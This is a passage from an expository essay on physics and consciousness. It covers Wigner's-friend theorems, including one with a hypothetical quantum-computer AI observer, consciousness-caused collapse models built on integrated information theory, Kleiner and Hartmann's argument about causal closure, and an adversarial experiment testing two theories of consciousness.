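| Physical Supervenience | Every thought depends on physical events in a limited region, such as a brain or processor | The single-mind version of many worlds: each person has one mind, which follows one branch at random |
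| Ego Absolutism | "My communicable thoughts are absolutely real", not just real relative to a world or an observer | Everett's many-worlds theory, QBism and relational quantum mechanics: facts about thoughts are relative |
| Friendliness | Anything that displays independent cognitive ability at least equal to mine has thoughts as real as mine | Spontaneous collapse theories: a computer in superposition may never trigger a collapse, so it need not have definite thoughts |
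| Human-level AI | Such an AI can run on a digital computer | Roger Penrose's approach: human thinking involves physical processes that no computer can reproduce |
| Universal quantum computing | Large, fast quantum computers are possible | Theories in which thinking causes collapse: the superposition would end when the computer had a thought |

Three of the assumptions together replace the earlier theorem's assumption that observed events are absolute. Jones and Müller (2024) explain in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* that Ego Absolutism makes my own thoughts objective, and that Friendliness extends this to other intelligent parties. Physical Supervenience then locates Charlie's thought in space and time, so that Local Agency applies to it. Some physicists say that quantum theory needs no interpretation, a position Wiseman and colleagues consider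 untenable because these physicists don't say which of the six assumptions they reject.

The experiment needs a friend that people would accept as a thinker and whose observation Alice could undo exactly. A human Charlie would fail the second requirement because his body would constantly leave traces of his result in the surrounding air, light and heat, all of which Alice would have to reverse. A photon is easy to reverse but doesn't think. A human-level AI on a quantum computer could meet both requirements, because its whole observation would be a series of reversible operations on a well-isolated machine. Wiseman and colleagues call this imagined program QUALL-E. People would judge its intelligence by talking to it, as they do with strangers online.

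QUALL-E's thoughts may take about a second, and no light signal must pass between Bob and the others during that time. In *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing*, Rieffel, Akbari Asanjan, Alam and colleagues (2024) say this requires a separation of at least the distance from the Earth to the Moon. AI has advanced greatly since the proposal, but quantum computers are still far too small for the experiment.

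Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, took a step in this direction on an IBM machine. Their simplest friend stores a result and sets a switch accordingly. The most elaborate uses a result to decide how much to bet on a later measurement, following a policy the researchers worked out in advance from the Born rule. S was 0.465 for the simple agent and 0.306 for the betting agent, both well above zero. But Alice's and Bob's qubits were on the same chip, which also generated the supposedly independent choices. A strict test would have needed the qubits to be about 1.8 kilometres apart. S fell as the agents became more complex. Ordinary noise can explain this, although Laux and Cavalcanti acknowledge that their data can't exclude an effect of complexity itself. The results could support conclusions about thoughts only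 if a few qubits can observe something.

### Two friends, or one?

Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, finds a gap in the theorem. Suppose Charlie's measurement turns him into two people, each conscious of a different result, and Alice's reversal turns them back into one. Each of the two could truly say that his thoughts were absolutely real. But "What did Charlie see?" would have two answers, so the single value c in the proof would not exist. Kent stresses that this need not be a many-worlds theory, since Alice and Bob would never split. The theorem therefore needs the further assumption that the number of thinkers stays the same.

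*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2026) describes a similar case that involves no quantum theory. Someone copies a sleeping woman named Freya. One copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green room. Both then go back to sleep, lose their memories of the rooms and merge into one Freya. Which colour Freya saw has no single answer, although every step obeyed classical physics.

Kent also objects to the word "thoughts", which Wiseman and colleagues chose over "consciousness" because thoughts are easier to identify and less controversial. He doubts that their reasons for the assumptions still hold if thoughts can be unconscious, and suggests requiring that they be conscious. His doubt seems right about Ego Absolutism, which Wiseman and colleagues defend by appealing to Descartes's certainty about his own thinking. But the change would make Friendliness much harder to accept. Someone who identifies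 experience with a particular kind of nerve activity could not agree that a program that converses like a person is conscious, though a functionalist could.

The theorem does not favour either side in the dispute over physicalism. A physicalist can reject Local Agency and adopt Bohmian mechanics, or reject Ego Absolutism and accept many worlds, without making experience part of physical law.

Many worlds may have trouble with the evidence argument, however. Kent takes an experiment in which result 1 has a probability of 1/3. In a theory with one world, a list of N results should compress to a length of about NH, where

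H = −⅓ log₂ ⅓ − ⅔ log₂ ⅔ ≈ 0.918,

and not much further. A list of 1,000 results should shrink to about 918 bits, and if it shrinks to 500, the physicist should doubt the theory. In many worlds, every possible list occurs and some successor of the physicist sees it. Kent concludes that no list could count against the theory, so no list supports it either. Defenders reply that people should give each branch a credence equal to its squared amplitude, so that a list that compresses to 500 bits would still be a surprise. Whether they can justify that rule without assuming it is the main point in dispute.

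### Starting with the observer

Müller draws a more radical lesson from Wigner's friend. Physicists normally predict what someone will see by modelling the world, locating the person in it and reading off the probabilities at that location. He argues that this method sometimes fails, because a theory may give no joint probabilities for everyone's observations. Each person might still be able to predict their own observations. He therefore treats "What should I expect to observe?" as a more basic question than "What is the world like?"

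In *Law without law*, he tries to answer it without assuming a world at all. An observer's state is a string of bits, which represents everything the observer has in mind at a given moment. The only postulate is that the present state fixes the chances of what comes next, according to a formula from the theory of computation. In simplified form, the chance that a string x continues with y is

p(y | x) = M(xy)/M(x), where M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of program).

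The sum includes every program whose output begins with x. Each extra bit of length halves a program's contribution, so short programs dominate the sum.

Suppose the cook's string so far records falling cups, sunrises and hot pans, all of which fit simple laws. A short program can generate that string by computing a world with those laws and printing what one inhabitant sees. The cook should therefore expect the next observation to fit the same laws. Müller proves that in the long run, observers will probably find that things look as if an external world obeyed simple laws of probability. This also offers an answer to the problem of Boltzmann brains. The chances of what the cook sees next depend only on the cook's state, so it makes no difference how many accidental copies of that state exist in the universe. A sudden collapse into chaos would take a longer program to generate, so the cook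 should not expect one.

The theory has large gaps. It implies simple laws but not which ones, so nobody has derived the electron's mass or the Schrödinger equation from it. The value of M depends on the programming language, and this dependence becomes unimportant only for very long strings. The postulate has no independent support, and a physicalist could reasonably ask why bit strings should follow it if no world makes them do so. Other people are also a problem for the theory. The cook's string may contain a waiter who behaves normally, but the probabilities of what the cook sees the waiter do need not match the probabilities of what the waiter sees. Müller calls the waiter a probabilistic zombie if they differ.

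Even if the whole derivation succeeds, Müller's theory also does not explain experience in the sense that concerns Goff, such as why any bit string is felt as pain. Müller says that his considerations apply only to "speakable" observations, which people can report, and not to questions such as whether two people's experiences of red are alike.

### Records and the order of knowing

Physicalists can accept nearly all of these arguments, because the test requires only that a theory allow for observers who keep reliable records of what happens. If a memory chip, rather than a brain, formed by chance in an empty universe and contained perfect data about exploding stars, the data would be just as worthless, although nobody supposes that the chip feels anything. The bare theory fails because it leaves no record of either "up" or "down". Wiseman and colleagues avoid the word "consciousness", and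 Müller's observers are strings of bits. Each case depends on whether a physical state carries information about something else.

Ismael explains why physicists can model such states without solving the mind-body problem. Observation is a physical process in which a system takes in information, stores it and uses it to guide action. She argues that any feature of experience left out of this account makes no difference to how bodies move, so physicists can ignore it. They also don't need to find a part of the brain that looks like an experience. A file in a word processor has no fixed place in the computer's memory, and an engineer who watched the circuits would see nothing that looks like a page, yet the circuits run the word processor. Ismael thinks the brain implements the mind in a similarly indirect way. If she is right, Goff's demand that the physical facts logically entail the everyday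 ones is too strict a test of whether a physical theory leaves room for observers.

Another reply is that even if every observation ends in someone's experience, this concerns only the order in which people find things out. Astronomers learn about stars through telescopes and eyes, but stars existed long before either. Likewise, people can know their experiences first and infer everything else from them without experience coming first in nature or the laws having to mention it.

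These replies work against anyone who infers the constraint on laws from the constraint on knowledge. They are less effective against Goff's own position, that people know about experience whether or not physicists use it as evidence. A laboratory staffed by zombies would have perfect records and publish the same papers. A physicalist who thinks these records would be evidence has to say whose evidence they would be. The physicalist could answer that they would be the zombies' evidence, since the zombies would use them to make successful predictions, and illusionists can accept that. Someone who thinks evidence requires a subject with experience will say that the zombies have no evidence. Both sides can agree that the laws of physics in the zombies' textbooks would be correct.

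Ismael considers the possibility that experience matters to physics after all because consciousness causes quantum states to collapse. If it did, consciousness would affect the movements of matter, and physicists could in principle detect it by this effect. She argues that it would then count as physical, "as far as physics is concerned". But if "physical" means "not fundamentally mental", discovering that consciousness causes collapse would refute physicalism.

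## Theories in which experience changes what matter does

Interactionists still have to say which equations govern matter in a brain when pain helps to move the cook's hand. Carroll describes two templates for such equations, one for each part of quantum dynamics. Anyone who completes a template has to show how the resulting equations fit with conservation laws and with locality, the rule that a field responds only to what is happening at the same point.

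### Changed odds and changed particles

The first template is the altered Born rule, p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ), in which a mental variable helps set the probability of each outcome. This need not violate conservation of energy, because two outcomes can have the same total energy. It is harder to reconcile with relativity. Suppose a particle in the cook's brain and another in a distant laboratory share the entangled state with zero total spin, so that whenever one is found to be up, the other is down. By the Born rule, each has a 50% chance of being up. If the cook's pain raised that chance to 60% for the particle in the brain, the laboratory particle would be found to be down 60% of the time. With enough such pairs, a physicist there could tell that the cook was in pain before a light signal could arrive. An interactionist might exempt entangled particles from the new rule, but particles in a warm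 brain constantly become entangled with their surroundings.

In the second template, the mental situation changes the particles themselves. Carroll imagines replacing the fixed masses and charges in the equation for quantum electrodynamics with

mₙ(S) and qₙ(S),

where S is the whole physical and mental situation. The speed of every chemical reaction in the cook's nerves depends on these numbers, so a pain that changed them slightly could affect what the cook says.

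But mass is a form of energy. An electron's mass is equivalent to about 511,000 electron volts, so raising it by one part in a million would take about half an electron volt. Doing this to every electron in a brain would take about as much energy as the brain uses in three weeks. Carroll asks whether a "mental sector" could supply the energy and later take it back. If so, an interactionist would need equations for that sector too. The template also violates locality, because S includes events all over the brain.

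### New powers for wholes

A believer in strong emergence might say that the known equations work for small numbers of particles and that something new happens in a system as complex as a brain. Collider experiments don't exclude this, but Carroll argues that nothing in physics makes it likely. A brain has about 10²⁷ particles, far more than any collider brings together, yet they are not densely packed. As his unit of length he takes the electron's Compton wavelength, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres, which is roughly the smallest region that can hold an electron without new particles appearing. A brain of 1,260 cubic centimetres contains more than 10³² cubes of that size, which leaves fewer than

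10²⁷/10³² = 10⁻⁵

particles per cube. By the standards of particle physics, a brain is almost empty, and nearly all of it is too far from any given electron to matter.

Density may be the wrong thing to measure. Believers in strong emergence usually think that organisation matters, and a brain is unusually well organised however thinly its particles are spread. Carroll's figures show only that physicists have no reasons of their own to expect new laws in the brain. His better argument is that an electron has no internal parts, so nothing in it could register that it was in a brain and not in a rock. Some bacteria do respond to a larger whole, switching genes on or off according to how crowded their colony is, but they have internal machinery that registers their surroundings.

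Goff replies in *Putting Consciousness First* that the electron need not change. On this view, the Core Theory could completely describe the powers of particles and fields. A conscious brain would have further powers, and both sets of powers together would determine what happens. Someone who knew the state of every particle in Goff's brain and relied on the Core Theory alone would predict some of the particles' later positions incorrectly. Goff nevertheless denies that this modifies the Core Theory. He describes it as a new neurobiological theory "kicking in", not as quantum field theory breaking down.

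Newton's physics provides a case where this distinction makes sense. Two balls with the same kind of electric charge attract each other by gravity and repel each other electrically. Counting repulsion as positive, the force between them is

F = −Gm₁m₂/r² + kq₁q₂/r²,

where G and k are constants. A physicist who used only the first term would get the motion wrong, but Newton's law would still be right about what gravity contributes. Goff in effect treats the Core Theory as the first term of a longer equation.

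Carroll's equation isn't naturally read that way, because it is meant to cover everything the particles do and leaves no term open for other contributions. Adding a term for the whole brain, even with the old terms unchanged, would produce a new equation for the electrons and raise the same questions about energy and locality. Goff's distinction is therefore a real one about which things have which powers, but it doesn't affect causal closure, which fails in either case.

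Goff also thinks the evidence against new powers is weaker than it looks. In earlier work he accepted Papineau's argument that researchers would probably have found such powers by now, but talking to neuroscientists made him doubt it. They know a lot about the chemistry of neurons and a fair amount about the large-scale functions of the brain, but little about how the cells carry out those functions. A single pixel of a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons. This gap in knowledge is a good reason not to rule out new powers, but it doesn't support believing in them.

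### Collapse as an opening for the mind

The textbook rule that measurement collapses a quantum state does not specify what counts as a measurement. In 1932, John von Neumann argued that the mathematics allows the collapse to occur anywhere in the chain from the instrument to the observer's perception. In 1939, Fritz London and Edmond Bauer placed it at the end of the chain, when the observer becomes conscious of the result. Eugene Wigner reached a similar conclusion in 1961 from a thought experiment in which a friend makes a measurement in a laboratory.

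In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2021), Chalmers and McQueen try to turn the idea that consciousness causes collapse into an exact theory. They explore the idea without endorsing it, and both have considerable sympathy for the many-worlds theory. They point out that physicists often reject the idea because it leads to dualism, while philosophers often reject dualism because a non-physical mind would have no role in physics. If consciousness causes collapse, the mind does have a role, so neither objection works against someone who holds both views. This reply is fair but is not evidence for either view. Carroll notes that several theories account for quantum measurements without giving the mind a special role.

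The idea that consciousness collapses quantum states doesn't strictly require dualism. If consciousness were a complex physical property, a basic law could make that property trigger collapse. Such a law would look strange beside the other laws of physics, but nothing in it would be fundamentally mental. So discovering that conscious brains collapse quantum states would refute physicalism only if the consciousness in the law were fundamental.

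In Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory, a superposition collapses when it involves sufficiently different gravitational fields. The collapse produces consciousness, rather than the reverse, so experience does not change what matter does.

Anyone who thinks that consciousness causes collapse also has to explain which quantity becomes definite. Henry Stapp proposes that it is whatever the person is observing, but he needs an extra process in the observer's mind to select it. Chalmers and McQueen choose a simpler option, in which consciousness itself resists superposition. Suppose that an electron is in a superposition of two places, a and b. A detector registers it and the cook looks at the detector, so the superposition spreads to the detector, the cook's eyes and the early stages of visual processing. When it reaches the brain states that go with experience, the whole chain collapses:

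|a⟩|detector a⟩|sees a⟩ + |b⟩|detector b⟩|sees b⟩ → |a⟩|detector a⟩|sees a⟩ or |b⟩|detector b⟩|sees b⟩.

Critics of quantum theories of the mind often object that a brain is too warm for delicate quantum states to survive in it. The objection does not apply here, because the theory needs only a process that selects one part of the superposition, and the neurons can behave normally in each part.

### Integrated information

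The philosopher David Albert objected to Wigner that a law about conscious systems predicts nothing until someone specifies exactly which systems are conscious. Chalmers and McQueen therefore borrow integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and Mørch used to explain how small minds could fuse. Chalmers and McQueen need a mathematically exact theory of consciousness, and there are few to choose from, but they don't claim that this one is true.

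The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how far the causal powers of a whole system go beyond those of its parts. Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, repeat Tononi's example of a digital camera with a million light sensors. If each sensor is either on or off, the camera can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. But the sensors don't affect one another, so the camera as a whole does nothing that the separate sensors don't already do, and few people would call it conscious.

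The simplest system with a phi above zero in Chalmers and McQueen's version has two elements, A and B, each either on or off. They swap states at every step, so if A is on now, B is certain to be on at the next step. If someone cuts the connection and feeds B a random signal instead, B is equally likely to be on or off. Phi is calculated from how much the least damaging cut of this kind changes the system's probabilities. It is 1 for this pair and 0 for two elements that don't interact. The theory therefore implies that the swapping pair has a tiny amount of consciousness, which many people will find hard to believe.

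Phi measures only the amount of consciousness. To describe the kind of experience, the theory uses a more complicated object that Chalmers and McQueen call a Q-shape. A Q-shape lists, for each part of a system, how the part's present state limits the earlier and later states of the whole. The swapping pair has the same phi when A is on and B is off as when both are off, but its Q-shape is different. On their reading of the theory, the pair would be equally conscious in both states but have different experiences.

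### Why a complete ban would freeze the brain

The simplest law would forbid superpositions of experience altogether, so that a brain collapsed the moment one was about to form. Wigner's remarks suggest something like this, but the quantum Zeno effect rules it out. On the usual assumptions, a brain state with pain and one without are orthogonal, which means that they have no overlap. The Schrödinger equation can take a brain from one to the other only through superpositions of the two, for example

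|ψ(t)⟩ = cos(ωt)|no pain⟩ + sin(ωt)|pain⟩,

where ω sets the speed of the change. Left alone, the change is complete when ωt = π/2. Now suppose that the state collapses n times at equal intervals along the way. The chance that it returns to "no pain" every time is

[cos²(π/2n)]ⁿ.

This chance is 78% with 10 collapses, 97.6% with 100, and about 99.8% with 1,000. A complete ban is equivalent to infinitely many collapses, which makes the chance 100%, so the cook could touch the pan and never feel the burn. Chalmers and McQueen add that nobody could ever wake from a nap, and that if the early universe contained no consciousness, none could have appeared later.

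In *Consciousness and the Problem of Quantum Measurment*, Broka (2019) avoids this result by denying that brain states with different experiences must be orthogonal. If a state with pain could overlap almost completely with a state without pain, the brain could jump from one to the other without passing through a forbidden superposition. Broka compares the allowed states to the solid parts of a Swiss cheese and the forbidden ones to its holes. The proposal is consistent, but it gives no rule for which states go with which experiences, so it is little help in predicting when a collapse will occur.

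### Letting the collapse take time

Chalmers and McQueen's solution allows superpositions of experience but makes them unstable. They adapt a theory by the physicist Philip Pearle in which collapse is gradual. Pearle compares it to a game between two gamblers, one with $60 and the other with $40, who toss a coin for a dollar at a time until one of them has all the money. The gambler who starts with $60 wins 60% of the time. The squared amplitudes in a superposition rise and fall at random in the same way, so a result that starts at 0.6 becomes the outcome 60% of the time, as the Born rule requires.

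In units where ħ = 1, the general equation is

dψ = [−iH dt + √λ(A − ⟨A⟩)dW − ½λ(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt]ψ.

The term with H, the energy operator, gives the ordinary Schrödinger evolution. A is the quantity that becomes definite, ⟨A⟩ is its average, dW is a small random step like the toss of the coin, and λ sets the strength of the collapse. Interference between two values a₁ and a₂ decays at a rate of ½λ(a₁ − a₂)², so superpositions of very different values disappear faster than superpositions of similar ones. In Pearle's theory, A is the mass density at each point. Chalmers and McQueen replace it with a set of quantities that describe the Q-shape.

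The cook can now come to feel the burn, because Schrödinger evolution has time to act before collapse reverses it. Consciousness can also arise in the first place. When a conscious organism first appeared in one small part of the universe's quantum state, the state would most likely collapse back to one without consciousness. But this would happen many times, and eventually the state would collapse to one with consciousness.

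For this to work, λ has to lie within limits. If it is too large, experience still freezes, and if too small, people would spend long periods in superpositions. Okon and Sebastián expect the values that work in Pearle's theory to work for a quantity based on consciousness too. That isn't obvious, because λ multiplies the square of A, and a value that suits mass density may not suit phi. Collapse also tends to add energy to matter, so it can't be too frequent or too violent. Like other collapse theories, this one also seems to need an absolute standard of simultaneity, which relativity does not provide. Chalmers and McQueen leave that problem aside.

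Chalmers and McQueen take more seriously the question of what a superposition of two experiences would be like. They lean towards the idea that it would be an experience of its own, which combines the two ordinary ones in a way that nobody could notice or report. This would differ from double vision, because someone with double vision reports seeing two objects, while someone in a superposition would report seeing one object in one place. They call the need for such states "a significant cost of the view". Allowing these states also removes much of Wigner's reason for the theory, which was that a superposition of experiences would be absurd. If brief ones are possible, the theory needs some other reason why they can't last.

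### The amount of experience or the kind

Okon and Sebastián propose a simpler law, in which phi is the quantity that becomes definite. Chalmers and McQueen think this has "a fatal problem". In their example, someone in a dark, isolated room looks at a screen in a superposition of blue and green. If the two experiences have the same phi, then a₁ − a₂ = 0 and the superposition doesn't collapse. Okon and Sebastián reply that the two results would affect the surroundings, and through them the observer, in so many different ways that phi would differ. Chalmers and McQueen answer that the observer in their example sees only the screen.

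Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, defends the simpler law without relying on the surroundings. Brains are noisy and irregular. Blue and green light would almost certainly excite different numbers of retinal cells, and each colour comes with its own memories and associations. So the two values of phi would probably differ, and a tiny difference might be enough for a rapid collapse. An experimenter could try to make the values equal by brightening one of the screens, but they would soon differ again as the person's thoughts wandered.

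An engineer could build a more regular observer, with one circuit for blue and an identical one for green. Kent argues that its two states would differ only in where the activity occurs, and that it would be very odd if moving a signal one millimetre to the left turned blue into green. In integrated information theory, the device has the same experience in both states, so there is no superposition of experiences to remove. Kent grants that other artificial networks might have different experiences with exactly equal phi. But nobody knows what such a network would experience in a superposition, and it might experience nothing. Kent's defence seems to answer the charge that the simpler law is already refuted. However, nobody has calculated phi for a human brain, so nobody knows whether the collapse would be fast enough.

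In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, McQueen, Durham and Müller (2026) find a difficulty for the more detailed law, which McQueen had helped to propose. That law should make superpositions of very different experiences collapse faster than superpositions of similar ones. They test this requirement on the swapping pair, whose four states are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the digits show whether A and B are on. By a natural measure, the Q-shapes of two states are 2 apart if one element differs and 4 apart if both do, so the states are related like the corners of a square, with 00 opposite 11 and 01 opposite 10.

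If only one quantity A governs the collapse, each of the four states has a single value of A, so the states are points on a line. The state with the lowest value has two neighbours on the square, and both must be equally far above it. They must therefore be at the same point, and a superposition of the two would never collapse. But they are opposite corners of the square, so their superposition should collapse faster than a superposition of adjacent corners.

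A second quantity would solve the problem for this pair, since a square fits in two dimensions. A law for all systems needs far more. For n elements with d states each, McQueen and colleagues put the number of quantities at up to

(2ⁿ − 1)(2dⁿ + 1).

That is 27 for the swapping pair and 385 for three elements with three states each. In the latest version of integrated information theory, all four states of the pair have the same experience, so the example no longer contains a superposition of experiences. But that version describes experiences by the relations among a system's parts, and a system of only five elements can have more than 13,000 such relations.

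The numbers are so large because, in this theory, an experience depends partly on what a system would do in states it is not in. A law that depends on experience has to include all those possibilities, while Pearle's needs only the actual distribution of mass. The same problem would arise for any theory that ties experience to the organisation of a brain as well as to its momentary activity. McQueen and colleagues do not claim to refute the idea that consciousness causes collapse. But a law with thousands of terms for five elements would not be as simple as the laws of physics, and Chalmers expected the basic laws about experience to be that simple.

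### A role like rolling dice

If a law of this kind is true, the cook's pain helps to make one outcome definite, but it does not make the cook any more likely to pull the hand away, because the probabilities still come from the Born rule. The behaviour would be the same if the matching brain states triggered the collapse on their own. Chalmers and McQueen concede most of this and describe experience in their theory as having "a sort of dice-rolling role". They reply that experience would still be the actual cause of the collapse, even if something else could have caused it. Panpsychists make the same reply when Carroll says that the inner nature of matter gets no credit for behaviour.

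The theory therefore doesn't explain why injury hurts. If the cook had felt pleasure on touching the pan, the odds of pulling away would have been the same. Experience could explain the fit between feelings and survival only if it changed the odds. Chalmers and McQueen mention the possibility that the experience of choosing makes intelligent actions more likely than they would be under the Born rule, but they don't find it attractive. Such a theory would fit Carroll's first template and would need some way to prevent faster-than-light signals.

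### Events without precedent

The physicists Marina Cortês and Lee Smolin, with Clelia Verde, try to find a place for experience in the nature of time. In *Temporal naturalism* (2013), Smolin argued that every experience happens now, and that nothing corresponds to "now" in the block universe, the picture in which past, present and future all exist equally. The three describe time as a process that makes indefinite things definite. They write that this process leaves the world "remade over and over again, event by event" (quoted in *Causal Set Quantum Gravity and the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, 2022).

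*Condensed Past, Thick Present* (2026) presents its proposal as a search for the precursors of consciousness in quantum mechanics. In this proposal, most events follow the precedent of similar earlier events, and physicists call these regularities laws. Events with no precedent lack this guide, and experience is expected to accompany them.

Goff welcomes the proposal because it changes physics openly, as Carroll asks, but he wants more detail about its empirical implications. The proposal also depends on what counts as a precedent. Described in enough detail, every brain state is new, but so is every arrangement of sand on a beach. Described in less detail, a burnt hand has countless precedents, including earlier burns to the same cook, and it hurts every time. Cortês, Smolin and Verde need a measure of similarity by which a familiar pain is new and a fresh pile of sand is not. The argument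 about time is also open to question because, as Goff points out, the passage of time is not undeniable in the way that experience is. In a block universe, each moment of the cook's life could include an experience that seems to be happening now.

### Acting where physics leaves room

The cognitive scientist Tom Froese starts from ordinary actions. In *Irruption and Absorption* he gives the example of stretching his arms to relieve a tense back. If his desire made a difference in its own right, he argues, some of the changes in his body can't be derived from earlier observable material causes, even in principle. Froese calls this kind of influence irruption. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* lists three axioms behind the theory:

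1. A person's motivations make a difference to the material basis of their behaviour.
2. Nobody can measure how they do so.
3. The material basis does not fully determine the behaviour.

In *Irruption Theory*, Froese uses these premises to derive the working hypothesis that the more motivated an action is, the less its material basis determines it. One advantage of this hypothesis is that researchers could look for the extra unpredictability even if they could never observe the motive at work.

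But unpredictability is a poor sign of a motive, since ordinary noise in the nervous system would look much the same. Strong motives also tend to make behaviour more predictable. For example, almost everyone who burns a hand will try to cool it. Physics also leaves less room for motives to act than the third axiom suggests, because quantum theory fixes the probabilities of events even when it doesn't fix the events. If motives don't change those probabilities, they have no more influence than consciousness does in Chalmers and McQueen's theory, where it triggers random outcomes without affecting how likely each one is. If they do, Froese needs a rule for how, and his own second axiom implies that nobody could find that rule by measurement.

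## Whether experiments could decide

Froese's theory is hard to test because, by its own axioms, nobody can measure how a motive acts on the body. Theories that leave the laws of physics unchanged may be even harder to test against one another. Kleiner and Hartmann (2023), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, argue that if two theories of consciousness both preserve causal closure, no experiment could distinguish between them. They conclude that closure is "unscientific" and that researchers should abandon it.

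### One button press

Suppose the cook volunteers for an experiment. A warm plate briefly touches the cook's arm, the cook presses a button if it hurts, and a computer records each press. One researcher thinks pain is a kind of activity at the front of the brain, and another thinks it is a kind of activity at the back. Both accept causal closure.

On one trial, the back of the brain responds strongly, the front hardly responds, and the cook does not press. According to the front theory, the cook felt no pain, while according to the back theory, the cook felt pain but could not report it. The researchers still agree about how the heat set off nerves in the arm, which neurons fired next and why no signal reached the finger. They therefore agree about what the computer recorded, so the recording can't be evidence for one theory over the other.

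Kleiner and Hartmann turn this into a general proof:

1. Every experimental result is a record that someone stores or transmits, whether on a hard disk, on paper or in sound waves. Introspection is no exception, because a person who wants to tell other scientists what they noticed has to speak, write or press something.
2. The physical state of the storage device determines the record. A hard disk, for example, stores data as the directions in which tiny regions of a film are magnetised, so two identical disks can't hold different data unless at least one region differs.
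3. A theory that respects closure leaves the physical events that natural science describes exactly as they are. Every physical event the theory mentions is one of these events, perhaps under another name.
4. Two such theories therefore imply the same state of the device, and so the same record.

In symbols, let N be the set of all physical events that natural science describes, now or in the future. Let T₁ and T₂ be the physical events that the two theories mention, and let d be the function that takes a set of events and gives the record. Then

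d(T₁) = d(N) = d(T₂).

The first equality holds because T₁ already includes the events in the storage device, so adding the rest of N does not change the record. The second holds for the same reason. If physics gives only probabilities, d gives the same set of possible records for both theories.

The theorem applies to the identity theory, functionalism and illusionism. It also applies to weak emergence, even when nobody could calculate the higher-level pattern in practice. But it applies equally to epiphenomenalism and to Chalmers's added psychophysical laws, so it gives dualists who leave physics unchanged no advantage over physicalists.

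### Temperature and genes

The argument may prove too much, because it also seems to imply that no experiment could have helped physicists choose between theories of temperature. No theory of temperature adds a force to molecular physics, and the motion of the molecules determines every thermometer reading.

Kleiner and Hartmann give two reasons why their result does not apply to temperature. First, experiments on temperature test thermodynamics, which deals with large-scale quantities and does not mention molecules. Relating it to molecular physics is a matter of reducing one theory to another. Second, in statistical physics the behaviour of the molecules depends on the temperature. The probability that a molecule is in a particular state with energy E is

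p ∝ exp(−E/kT),

with T and k as in the gas equation. Someone with a different theory of how temperature relates to molecules would have to change these probabilities, so rival theories of temperature disagree about what molecules do.

This seems right about temperature, but rival theories of consciousness usually disagree about physical events too. They can do so without denying closure, which in the ordinary sense requires only that physical events have physical causes and doesn't specify which events occur. Biologists once disagreed about whether genes were made of protein or DNA. Neither side proposed new forces, but experiments settled the question because the two sides expected different molecules to carry inherited traits.

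Kleiner and Hartmann use a stricter definition, on which a theory respects closure only if every physical event it mentions belongs to N. If a neuroscientist wrongly predicts a burst of frontal activity, the prediction breaks closure on this definition, even though it is an ordinary mistake about the brain. Kleiner and Hartmann do allow that experiments may show a theory to be wrong about physical events. They have proved that no experiment can distinguish between theories that agree with natural science about every physical event, which is far from showing that closure is unscientific. Researchers could also test closure itself by looking for neurons that fire without a sufficient physical cause.

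The more limited result still matters, because it applies to the cook's silent trial. To go further, the researchers need a rule about reports, such as "a person in pain who is paying attention will nearly always press the button". Together with this rule, the back theory predicts that strong activity at the back will nearly always lead to a press. If such activity leads to a press only half the time, either the back theory or the rule is wrong, and the recordings don't show which.

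In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff argues that rules of this kind are controversial and may be impossible to justify by experiment. His example is the dispute over "overflow", the idea that people have experiences they cannot attend to. If overflow occurs, someone who sincerely reports feeling nothing may still have felt something. Goff cites the philosopher Matthias Michel, who argues that researchers have debated for 150 years where in the brain consciousness is located without narrowing the options much.

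Some features of experience may be impossible to study through people's reports. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, calls a feature "non-collatable" if there is no reasonable way to find out whether two people in an experiment share it. What red looks like may be such a feature, although experimenters can still study how similar red and orange look to each person.

### Testing two theories of the brain

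The researchers in the example are invented, but neuroscientists do disagree about the roles of the front and back of the brain in consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain suddenly amplifies it (called "ignition") and broadcasts it across a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is especially important. Supporters of integrated information theory expect consciousness to depend mainly on a region towards the back.

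*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an adversarial collaboration that tested the two theories against each other. Supporters of both theories designed the experiment together and agreed in advance on what would count against each theory. Researchers with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data.

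The 256 participants performed the same task while the researchers measured their brain activity in one of three ways. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with machines that detect the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. Participants looked at clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button only for a few target pictures, so on most trials the researchers could study seeing without the brain activity involved in responding.

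The two theories made different predictions about three questions. The results below are from the implanted electrodes.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Prefrontal cortex must carry the information | The back of the brain is enough | A computer could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from the back and about 70% from the front, where guessing gives 50%. It could tell which way a face was turned only from the back |
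| How does the brain maintain what a person sees? | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration. In the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts |
| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal cortex, briefly, with areas that respond to faces or objects | Areas within the back, throughout the experience | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

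The missing second burst is the most serious problem for workspace theory. Poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain it, since many prefrontal electrodes responded when the picture appeared, and the same analysis found the double response in ten electrodes elsewhere. Participants' experience also clearly changed when a picture gave way to a blank screen. The most serious problem for integrated information theory is that synchrony at the back of the brain did not last. That evidence is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for this prediction. Using a different measure of connectivity, the researchers found brief links to the prefrontal cortex of the kind workspace theory predicts. Ferrante and colleagues did not declare a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence.

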